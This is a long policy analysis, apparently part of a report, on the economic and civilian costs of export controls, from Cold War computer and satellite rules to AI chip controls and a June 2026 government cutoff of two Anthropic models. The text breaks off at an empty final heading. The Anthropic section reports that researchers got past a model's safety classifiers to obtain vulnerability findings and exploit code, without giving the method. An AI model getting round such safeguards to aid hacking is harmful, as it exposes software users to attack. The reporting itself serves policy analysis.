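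Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, attacked the study on other grounds. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, he called it "comments by a group of largely interested parties", because the panel included executives of Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. Later that year he complained in the Multinational Monitor that "commercial greed" was threatening six years of work. However, the panel's chairman was a former head of the Air Force, and its members included a former defence secretary and a former director of the NSA.

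The Pentagon's estimates of the benefits were no more reliable. It calculated that the United States would have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence if the Soviet Union got the technology it was being refused. The panel doubted the figures, and the Pentagon declined to supply the data behind them. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cited a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet use of Western technology already cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. Even if that figure was right, it measured the damage from technology the Soviet Union had obtained, so it doesn't show how much damage the controls prevented.

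Finan estimated that the controls cost American firms about four times as much in sales to the West as in sales to the Soviet bloc. Companies in Europe told the panel that they were switching to other suppliers because they no longer considered the United States reliable. This is the cost of lost confidence in the formula for forgone benefit, and here it was probably larger than the cost of the denial itself. A follow-up study, the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), attributed almost all the economic damage to rules that the United States applied and its allies did not.

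### Computers that outgrew the limits

The follow-up study found no good estimate of what export controls had cost the computer industry, and judged them at most a secondary factor in its decline. Its main criticism was that officials changed the limits too slowly, so exporters still needed licences for machines that had become common and that foreign companies had learned to make.

Officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of the performance thresholds in today's AI chip controls. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) traces how the export limit rose. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country, and the table gives the limits for a group that included China, Russia and India.

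| Year announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2001 new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, so all of them would have counted as supercomputers under the 1992 rule. The 2002 increase reportedly came after Intel launched its Itanium chip, because a popular type of server with 32 of these chips ran at 190,000 MTOPS.

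Each increase removed most of the civilian burden that had built up since the last one. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. The industry said the controls were reducing its market share, but China bought only about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components in 2001. McLoughlin and Fergusson call American reliance on such markets minimal.

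The bigger problem was that the limits no longer stopped determined buyers from getting computing power, because they could link many ordinary machines into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One Indian computing centre was advertising clusters even though it was on an American list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes. Clusters were an imperfect substitute, because operators had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer's software did automatically.

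Some buyers evaded the rules in simpler ways. After the United States refused several applications from Russia, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers without a licence. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military institute, which returned it after American officials found out.

Allies sometimes objected when the United States loosened its controls. In 1993 Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, protested when Washington raised the limit in their joint agreement without consulting it, and chose a lower limit for itself. The European Union later complained about another American relaxation for the same reason. Congress also slowed the loosening. A 1997 law made exporters notify the government before selling China or Russia any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and delayed each increase in that figure by six months. In January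 2001 President Clinton said he would have liked to end the computer controls but the law required him to keep them.

Export controls on computers still exist. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) with a measure based on trillions of calculations per second (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The department was still raising the performance limit in 2016 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*).

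It's hard to tell how much time the Cold War controls bought. The 1987 panel thought the West was five to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union, and McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the poor state of Soviet technology, confirmed after 1989, showed CoCom's effect. But central planning would have held Soviet computing back anyway, and the panel thought even an influx of Western technology was unlikely to narrow the gap much if the West kept innovating.

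### Satellites

American companies used to launch commercial communications satellites on cheap Chinese rockets, several of which failed in the 1990s. Engineers from two manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, took part in inquiries into the failures, and critics suspected their advice would also improve China's missiles. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate. Congress then moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999.

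A satellite that carried television channels now counted legally as a weapon. Its manufacturer needed the State Department's approval to sell it, even to a close ally, and often to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or insurer. A European company that used a listed American part needed permission from the US government to send the finished satellite to another country, and the government would not allow it to go to China.

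The main substitute came from France. Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite without American parts on the munitions list and sold it as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern that list. China could buy these satellites and launch them on its own rockets. But some controlled American parts ended up in the satellites. Their American maker, Aeroflex, agreed in 2013 to pay $8 million to settle charges that it had exported controlled components without the right licences. Thales Alenia gave up the product line.

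American manufacturers' share of world satellite revenue fell from over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to roughly 40 per cent a decade later. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, blamed the export rules and estimated that they had cost $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or almost $2 billion a year. Companies that responded to a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force reported much smaller losses. They attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales to the rules over four years, or about $0.6 billion a year.

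Estimates based on market share depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the rules. The late 1990s were an unusually good time for American manufacturers, who were building large fleets of satellites for the phone companies Iridium and Globalstar. Both companies soon went bankrupt, and orders dropped after the telecommunications crash of 2000. European manufacturers were also merging and becoming more competitive. The survey's questions about particular sales avoid some of these problems, but the companies that answered them had an incentive to blame regulation. The rules probably cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but they can't explain the whole fall in its market share.

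Viewers and phone users lost very little, because a European satellite does the same job as an American one. Most of the cost fell on a few large manufacturers and the small companies that supplied them. The armed forces bought components from many of the same suppliers, and officials began to worry that losing export sales would weaken those suppliers. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could return to the dual-use list without harming national security. Congress then let the president move them, and most of the new rules took effect in November 2014, more than fifteen years after the original change. The ban on exports to China remained, but China had meanwhile developed its own satellites and launched them for Nigeria and Venezuela.

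### Who paid, and who could change the rules?

Foreigners who lost access to American products couldn't vote in the United States, so most of the effective pressure came from companies that wanted to sell to them. Those companies become most alarmed when foreign rivals appear, because customers who switch may never come back. But foreign users who have found a good substitute are no longer losing much. The United States eased its satellite restrictions after Europe had offered an alternative, and raised its computer limits as similar machines became common elsewhere. In these cases it relaxed the rules when they were harming foreign users less than before, which doesn't quite fit the argument from civilian cost.

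Encryption fits the argument better. The controls lasted about fifty years, and Diffie and Landau judge that they worked for the first forty, when few civilians wanted encryption. They lasted only about five years after Netscape brought encryption to ordinary web users. By then Americans were losing security too, and software companies, civil-liberties groups and members of Congress were campaigning for change. Satellite manufacturers had no such allies among the public, and their problem lasted about fifteen years rather than five.

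Who could change the rules also mattered. Presidents could raise the computer limits after reporting to Congress, so they could loosen the controls in small steps while keeping them in place. Congress had moved satellites to the munitions list by law, so taking them off required another law.

A control can achieve its purpose even if it later collapses. Intelligence officials told the National Research Council that encryption would eventually spread and that they wanted to delay it. The controls had some success by that standard, but they still left people exposed to attacks in 2015.

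All three cases are American, and they are well known partly because the government reversed its policy. Less controversial controls get less attention. For example, the United States has restricted exports of thermal cameras for decades, although hunters, builders and firefighters use them. Many cheaper models still record no more than nine frames a second because slower cameras are easier to export.

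## How did governments and analysts weigh the cost of restricting AI chips?

Earlier export limits on computers mostly kept fast machines from a few countries. The United States took the same approach to AI chips in 2022, extended it to most of the world in January 2025, and dropped the extension four months later. It now licenses the sale of some advanced chips even to China. Each change reflected a new judgement about the drawbacks of restricting chips.

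### The first controls on China

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Fast connections between chips matter a lot for training large models but very little for playing video games. Officials described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on few products. In August 2022, Nvidia had warned investors that a new licence requirement put about $400 million of its sales that quarter at risk.

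Nvidia soon recovered much of that business by designing versions of its best chips with slower connections, the A800 and later the H800, which it could legally sell to China. Because Chinese buyers could still get these chips, the controls did them little harm and achieved little. DeepSeek, for example, trained the model behind its breakthrough of early 2025 on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 the Commerce Department switched to a measure called total processing performance, which ignores connection speed, and Nvidia responded with a much weaker chip, the H20. The department let exporters send China some fast chips that were not meant for data centres, such as gaming chips, if they gave notice first.

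Smugglers also moved chips to China through other countries. Partly for this reason, Washington began requiring licences in 2023 for chip exports to much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025).

### The diffusion rule and its exemptions

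A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued controls on AI chip exports to the whole world. In the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, officials warned that AI could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. They also expected AI to improve access to healthcare, education and food if approved organisations ran it securely. They tried to preserve most of these benefits by exempting most buyers from the controls.

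These limits applied to a large middle tier of countries, between the top tier of eighteen close allies and the countries under arms embargo. The limits are measured in Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time.

| Buyer | Limit, in H100s or their equivalent |
|---|---|
| Any small buyer in the middle tier | About 1,700 a year without a licence |
| All other buyers in one middle-tier country | 50,000 in total from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement |
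| A middle-tier company with security approval | 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
| An American or allied company with security approval | 7 per cent of its chips in any one middle-tier country, 25 per cent outside the top tier altogether |

According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the small-buyer exemption covered the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research institutes. It let a buyer order up to 1,700 chips a year without a licence. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* values 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, which would make 1,700 worth more than $40 million. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this limit far too generous, since a smuggler could set up several shell companies and buy that many chips through each. They suggested lowering it to about 300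 chips.

The rule therefore mainly burdened people who wanted to build very large data centres. Someone in Lisbon or Delhi could still use ChatGPT, and American cloud companies could still build data centres there, within limits.

Officials also considered substitutes when they controlled model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that the control exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, however much computing power its training took. Each release of a better open-weight model would have exempted more closed models. In terms of the forgone-benefit formula, the government was trying to restrict a model only while users had no equal substitute.

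CSIS noted that anyone who trained a powerful model on American chips could escape the control by publishing the weights. The rule therefore had the side effect of encouraging a step that cannot be reversed. Chinese companies already led in open-weight models and stood to gain if more developers in the middle tier published their weights.

CSIS also calculated that the national cap would shrink from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 of its GB300s. That comparison is a little misleading, because 13,000 GB300s provide as much computing power as 50,000 H100s. But a fixed amount of computing power gives a country less of a lead each year as data centres elsewhere grow. The old MTOPS limits on computers went out of date in the same way.

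### Why countries in the middle tier objected

The rule put 10 members of the European Union in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the Parliament complained that different tiers would split the single market. Goods normally move freely between Germany and Poland, but a German firm would often have needed American permission to send chips to a Polish data centre.

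Poland's case suggests that immediate losses were only a small part of the concern. According to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025), a deputy minister said that the country was using less than 10 per cent of its new limit. Even if Poland had doubled its use every year, it would have taken more than three years to reach the cap. The deputy minister said the rule would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026, but was worried about the longer term. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist who had led a state AI research centre, took the rule to mean that middle-tier countries should forget about building their own superintelligence.

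CSIS took that complaint seriously, though it accepted that few of these countries were likely to build leading models. It argued that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it will probably lose. Developing countries have a similar complaint about nuclear exports. CSIS expected some of the countries facing chip restrictions to build a modest AI industry that did not depend on Washington. It thought this gradual shift was more likely than a rush to buy Chinese chips, which were one or two generations behind.

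A few countries did stand to lose a lot of business. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most, as its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. But some of Malaysia's loss would have come from turning away customers that the rule was meant to stop, such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which planned to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity. Oracle, an American cloud company with $6.5 billion of planned investment in Malaysia, also faced a cut and campaigned loudly against the rule. Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach", TechTarget reported.

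### From rationing chips to promoting them

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule's paperwork would stifle American innovation and that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries "downgraded" to the second tier. The caps had not yet kept chips from anyone, but sellers and foreign governments had objected to the losses they expected, and a new president who disliked his predecessor's policies was willing to listen.

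In July the new administration published an AI Action Plan. Its opening, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military rewards. On that view, the United States loses influence as well as money when it refuses a sale. The administration set up a programme to help companies sell packages of American chips, models and software abroad. In November 2025 it approved the sale of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia. The diffusion rule's basic cap would have allowed each country about 13,000 over three years, though an approved company could have had more.

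Policy on China changed even faster. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how the administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In the meantime Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell. In August the government asked for 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. In December President Trump said he would allow China to buy the H200, a far better chip than the H20, and that the government would take 25 per cent.

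Records released by a House committee in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved licences for 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to send to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), quoting the Washington Post, puts Nvidia's share at almost 580,000. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, with more memory. If most of Nvidia's chips were H200s, the government approved more than eleven times as many for China in six months as the Biden rule would have allowed most buyers in Poland, combined, over three years.

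EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries for these approvals are marked "Approved, not shipped". Nobody outside the companies and governments involved seems to know how many chips arrived.

The buyers also show how hard it is to restrict only military use. Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but they also run everyday services, such as messaging and online shopping, for hundreds of millions of people.

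### The rule of November 2026

While licensing chips for China, the administration tightened the rules on chips elsewhere. A regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

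The same regulation requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because dealers might divert them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had predicted in 2025 that smuggling would keep shifting from country to country and that officials would have to chase it. They thought officials might eventually tire of this and return to something like the tiers.

American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt from the licence requirement, though exporters must report the sales. A Malaysian business can therefore still rent computing from an American cloud company, and its users may hardly notice the rule. But a Malaysian data-centre company has to wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia does not need. The exemption gives governments a good reason to want sovereign AI, meaning capacity they control themselves.

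The regulation also formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. By then the department had restricted access to two Anthropic models through an order to a single company.

### What the think tanks counted

Analysts disagreed about the cost of controls partly because they counted different things. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy weighed three aims against one another: keeping control of the technology, promoting American sales, and using chips as leverage in negotiations. They gave no total in dollars. They worried most that cutting off allies could weaken the controls themselves. China cannot make the best chips without foreign equipment, and Japan and the Netherlands sell much of it. If Washington cut off its allies, those two governments might stop helping to keep that equipment out of China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to keep the tiers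 but move Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole EU into the top one, and raise India's limit.

In RAND's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) asked whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. By that standard, the rule's success depended on where the world's computing power ended up and on whose terms, not only on lost sales. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that supported the approach, argued in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* that chips were the main bottleneck for every AI company in every country, and therefore the most promising thing to control.

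The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) considered the American lead over China in AI capability, which it expected to widen as the controls took hold if technical trends continued. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) modelled what American chipmakers would lose in a complete break with the Chinese market. In its model, lower sales led to less research, which led to weaker companies and fewer jobs. A complete break would be much more drastic than the AI chip controls, which leave American firms free to sell China many ordinary chips, so ITIF's result is best read as a warning about what could happen if the restrictions escalated.

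Technology companies help fund ITIF, and CSIS and CNAS also have corporate donors. RAND and CNAS have received grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. These funding ties don't make an estimate wrong, but what an organisation chooses to count can affect its estimate as much as its arithmetic does.

The debate in Washington mostly left out foreign users. Supporters of the controls wanted to deprive Chinese companies of computing power, and critics talked mainly about American sales. Yet the controls harm civilians if a chip shortage makes patients at a Chinese hospital wait longer for an AI tool. The Biden White House partly recognised this, saying that the rule would keep embargoed countries from training advanced models on chips abroad but still let them use those chips for ordinary purposes such as banking and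 telecommunications.

### The New York Fed study

The most detailed evidence on American suppliers comes from Crosignani, Silva and colleagues, economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts. They studied how American companies fared after the government put their Chinese customers under export controls. They measured the companies' abnormal returns, the part of a change in share price that movements in the wider market don't explain.

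In the 2024 version of the study, Crosignani and colleagues found that the average affected supplier's shares fell by 2.5 per cent, a loss of $857 million, and that losses across all the suppliers totalled $130 billion. Suppliers' profits and employment also fell, and banks lent them less. Many dropped Chinese customers that were not under controls, presumably because they feared more restrictions. The researchers found no sign that suppliers made up for this by finding new partners at home or in friendly countries.

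By these numbers, the average supplier was worth about $34 billion, so the study is largely about big companies. It covers controls on Chinese customers in general, and many of the suppliers had nothing to do with AI chips. The $130 billion is a one-time fall in value. Share prices already reflect the profits investors expect in future years, so adding lost profits to the total would count them twice. The losses fell on shareholders, employees and lenders. The study can't be used to measure how much worse off anyone was because they couldn't get a product.

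The findings support one part of the critics' case. Export controls hurt the companies whose technology they protect, and the harm extends beyond the sales the government forbids.

### Are the lost sales small?

Supporters argue that the lost sales are small compared with the computing lead the restrictions preserve. Nvidia's accounts make it plausible that the lost sales are small. In the year to January 2025, the company sold $17.1 billion of products to customers in China, including Hong Kong, out of total sales of $130.5 billion. If it had lost all those sales, Elwell's rule of thumb would put the real loss to the American economy at between $0.9 billion and $6 billion a year, less than the sales themselves because people and factories can do other work. The true figure might be higher, since Nvidia earns unusually large profits on each chip. It might be close to zero when chips are scarce,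 because other customers will buy the chips that China can't.

Critics reply that companies pay for research out of sales, so lost sales mean less research. But Nvidia's research spending rose from $8.7 billion to $12.9 billion that same year, with the controls in force. Nvidia gained far more from the AI boom than it lost to the controls. The argument is stronger for companies that make chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials, one of the largest, got more than a third of its revenue from China in 2024, and no comparable boom would have replaced all of that.

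### Do the controls pay for Chinese substitutes?

The critics' more serious claim is that denying China chips creates the competitor the controls are supposed to hold back. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which spends the money on better chips. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites a study that found American controls led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations between 2007 and 2019. But the study covers years before the AI chip controls, and a company can file high-quality patents without being able to make enough chips.

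Sales of American chips would hold Huawei back if it has spare factory capacity and too few customers, because each Nvidia chip sold in China would take an order away from it. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, those sales would add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

The evidence so far favours the second possibility. In June 2025 the official in charge of American export controls told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. American companies later applied to export 3.4 million to China, which suggests that Chinese demand far exceeded domestic supply. Buyers may ask for more than they expect to get, so applications can exaggerate demand, but this gap is very large. Huawei also got many of the main components of its earlier AI chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through an intermediary. Its sales in those years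 therefore partly reflect a leak in the controls and overstate what China could make by itself.

Beijing has its own reasons to want substitutes for American chips. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls. In 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 even though Washington had allowed sales again. If Beijing prefers that they buy from Huawei, American permission to sell won't win back the whole market. The critics can fairly answer that the controls strengthened that preference, and the reversals of 2025 can only have made American supply look less dependable.

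### What Chinese models can and can't prove

Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. In 2026 they lagged by three to eight months, depending on the test, and the gap in hacking ability has narrowed since 2025. CNAS's forecast of a widening gap has not clearly come true.

This does not show how well China would have done under strict controls, although critics can take it as proof that the controls failed. Besides Chinese chips, Chinese developers had H800s and H20s that they bought legally, smuggled chips, and computing power rented in places such as Malaysia. Some also trained their models on the outputs of American ones. The US government partly loosened the controls that CNAS expected to have a stronger effect.

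Nobody knows how well China would have done without controls, either. Chinese companies might have bought several times as many chips and taken the lead, or they might have relied on Nvidia and left Huawei with fewer customers. Comparing China with other countries doesn't help much. Germany and Japan could buy all the chips they could afford throughout this period, and neither has produced a model as good as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so access to chips clearly isn't enough. China has far more AI engineers and much larger technology companies than either.

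Comparing the best models also leaves out how much AI each country can run. A company can train one excellent model with a few thousand chips, but it needs many more to serve hundreds of millions of people or run large numbers of AI agents. The United States has far more AI chips than China. If the controls are working, China may have slower service, higher prices and fewer users, even if its best model scores close to the best American ones.

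The two sides also focus on different time periods. The controls limit China's computing power now, whereas a stronger Huawei or a group of resentful middle-tier countries would take years to emerge. CSIS acknowledged that alienating those countries might be acceptable if AI as capable as people were only two or three years away. But it thought the diffusion rule could defeat its own purpose if the United States wanted to stay at the centre of the world's AI industry for decades.

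## What did the June 2026 cutoff of two Anthropic models cost?

Chip controls affect ordinary users slowly, if at all. In June 2026 the US government instead restricted a model that people were already using, and they lost access the same evening. The order applied in every country, and the model was one of the most capable ever offered to the public. Although the restriction lasted only eighteen days, it is the closest thing so far to a direct test of denying people frontier AI.

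### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in important software. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block risky requests.

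On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had found a way around some of those safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not describe the threat.

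The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable.

Two weeks later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

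### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people register for an AI service with little more than an email address. A company can guess a user's location from the internet connection, but cheap software can disguise it, and location does not reveal citizenship. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic would therefore have had to screen users inside the United States as well as abroad.

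An AI company could presumably learn to check who its customers are, as banks do, but not in one evening. Its business customers would have had work to do as well. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of staff who use AI. So complying with the rule would have been expensive even if Anthropic had managed to keep serving Americans.

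Axios reports that Anthropic was already keeping its best models from foreign adversaries. The order therefore mainly cut off allies, foreigners living in the United States and, as a side effect, American citizens.

The June order denied access almost perfectly, because Anthropic controlled the running models and could switch them off within hours. That conflicts with R Street's conclusion that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. But the government couldn't deny the models to some people without denying them to everyone, whereas a nuclear supplier can refuse to sell one country a centrifuge without cutting off anyone else's electricity.

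### Was access to a model an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds for the letter, a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is a strange basis for a rule that applied to citizens of every country, and Mayer Brown calls this use of it unprecedented.

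*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, asks whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner chats with its model. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the parameters or the source code. The Commerce Department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. In 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it.

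The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs, even though a skilled person can work out their source code with enough effort. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that it didn't already have that power.

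Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the order a week later, apparently before any court had ruled. The encryption controls ended in much the same way, with the government changing the rules while the legal question was still open.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed there had been no interagency review. The lack of review helps explain how officials could act within a day. It also meant that the State Department, which would have to deal with angry allies, had no formal say.

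### The government's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and until recently Trump's AI czar, gave the administration's side on Saturday. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that officials had warned Anthropic about the bypass and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or pull the model. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the flaw.

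In a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), Sacks argued that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos get its hacking abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic itself had decided Mythos 5 was too great a security risk to release publicly. Mayer Brown doubted the legal theory but thought the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis.

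Officials also responded to the charge that they had singled out one company. One told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos, and that any model that capable would have to go through the administration. Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had found very little. They had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

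Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a bypass that worked broadly. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic argued that perfect safeguards are probably impossible at present, so a standard of withdrawing models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if it applied to every developer. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

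Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so her review was not fully independent, but nobody in government has publicly contradicted her on the details. The evidence favours Anthropic on whether this particular finding was dangerous.

More broadly, the officials worried that someone who had got past the safeguards within days of the launch might do so again with worse results. Comparisons with weaker models don't rule that out. By Anthropic's account, government testers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, and by 30 June nobody had found a broad bypass. The officials' fear was reasonable, but nothing made public suggests that it had come true.

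Some people suspected other motives. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Reece (2026) noted on his blog that Sacks denied this dispute was behind the order, but added that the mistrust must surely have influenced both sides. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the denial harder to believe when he wrote that weekend that every passing day vindicated his decision to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026). A third theory was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without permission. Froman lists all three theories in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* and doubts that anyone will ever know which was decisive.

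### What users lost

Fable had been on sale for only three days when it was cut off. Although Anthropic described it as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", few of them can have used it much, and hardly any business can have rebuilt its software around it. The cutoff therefore caused little of the disruption that usually makes sudden cutoffs expensive.

Users also had good substitutes. All of Anthropic's older models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which handles the requests that Fable's classifiers block, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. There seems to be no published count of Fable's users, but if ten million people valued it at $30 a month more than the next-best model, they would have lost $180 million in value over the eighteen days. That is about a thousandth of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate American users gain from chatbots in a year.

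Anthropic made up for some of the loss. At launch, paid subscriptions included Fable at no extra cost until 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. When the model came back, Anthropic included it again until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance.

Anthropic's fix may affect users for longer than the cutoff did. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Programmers will face these false alarms every day until Anthropic improves the classifier, so in the long run they could easily lose more to them than they lost in eighteen days without the model.

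### What defenders lost

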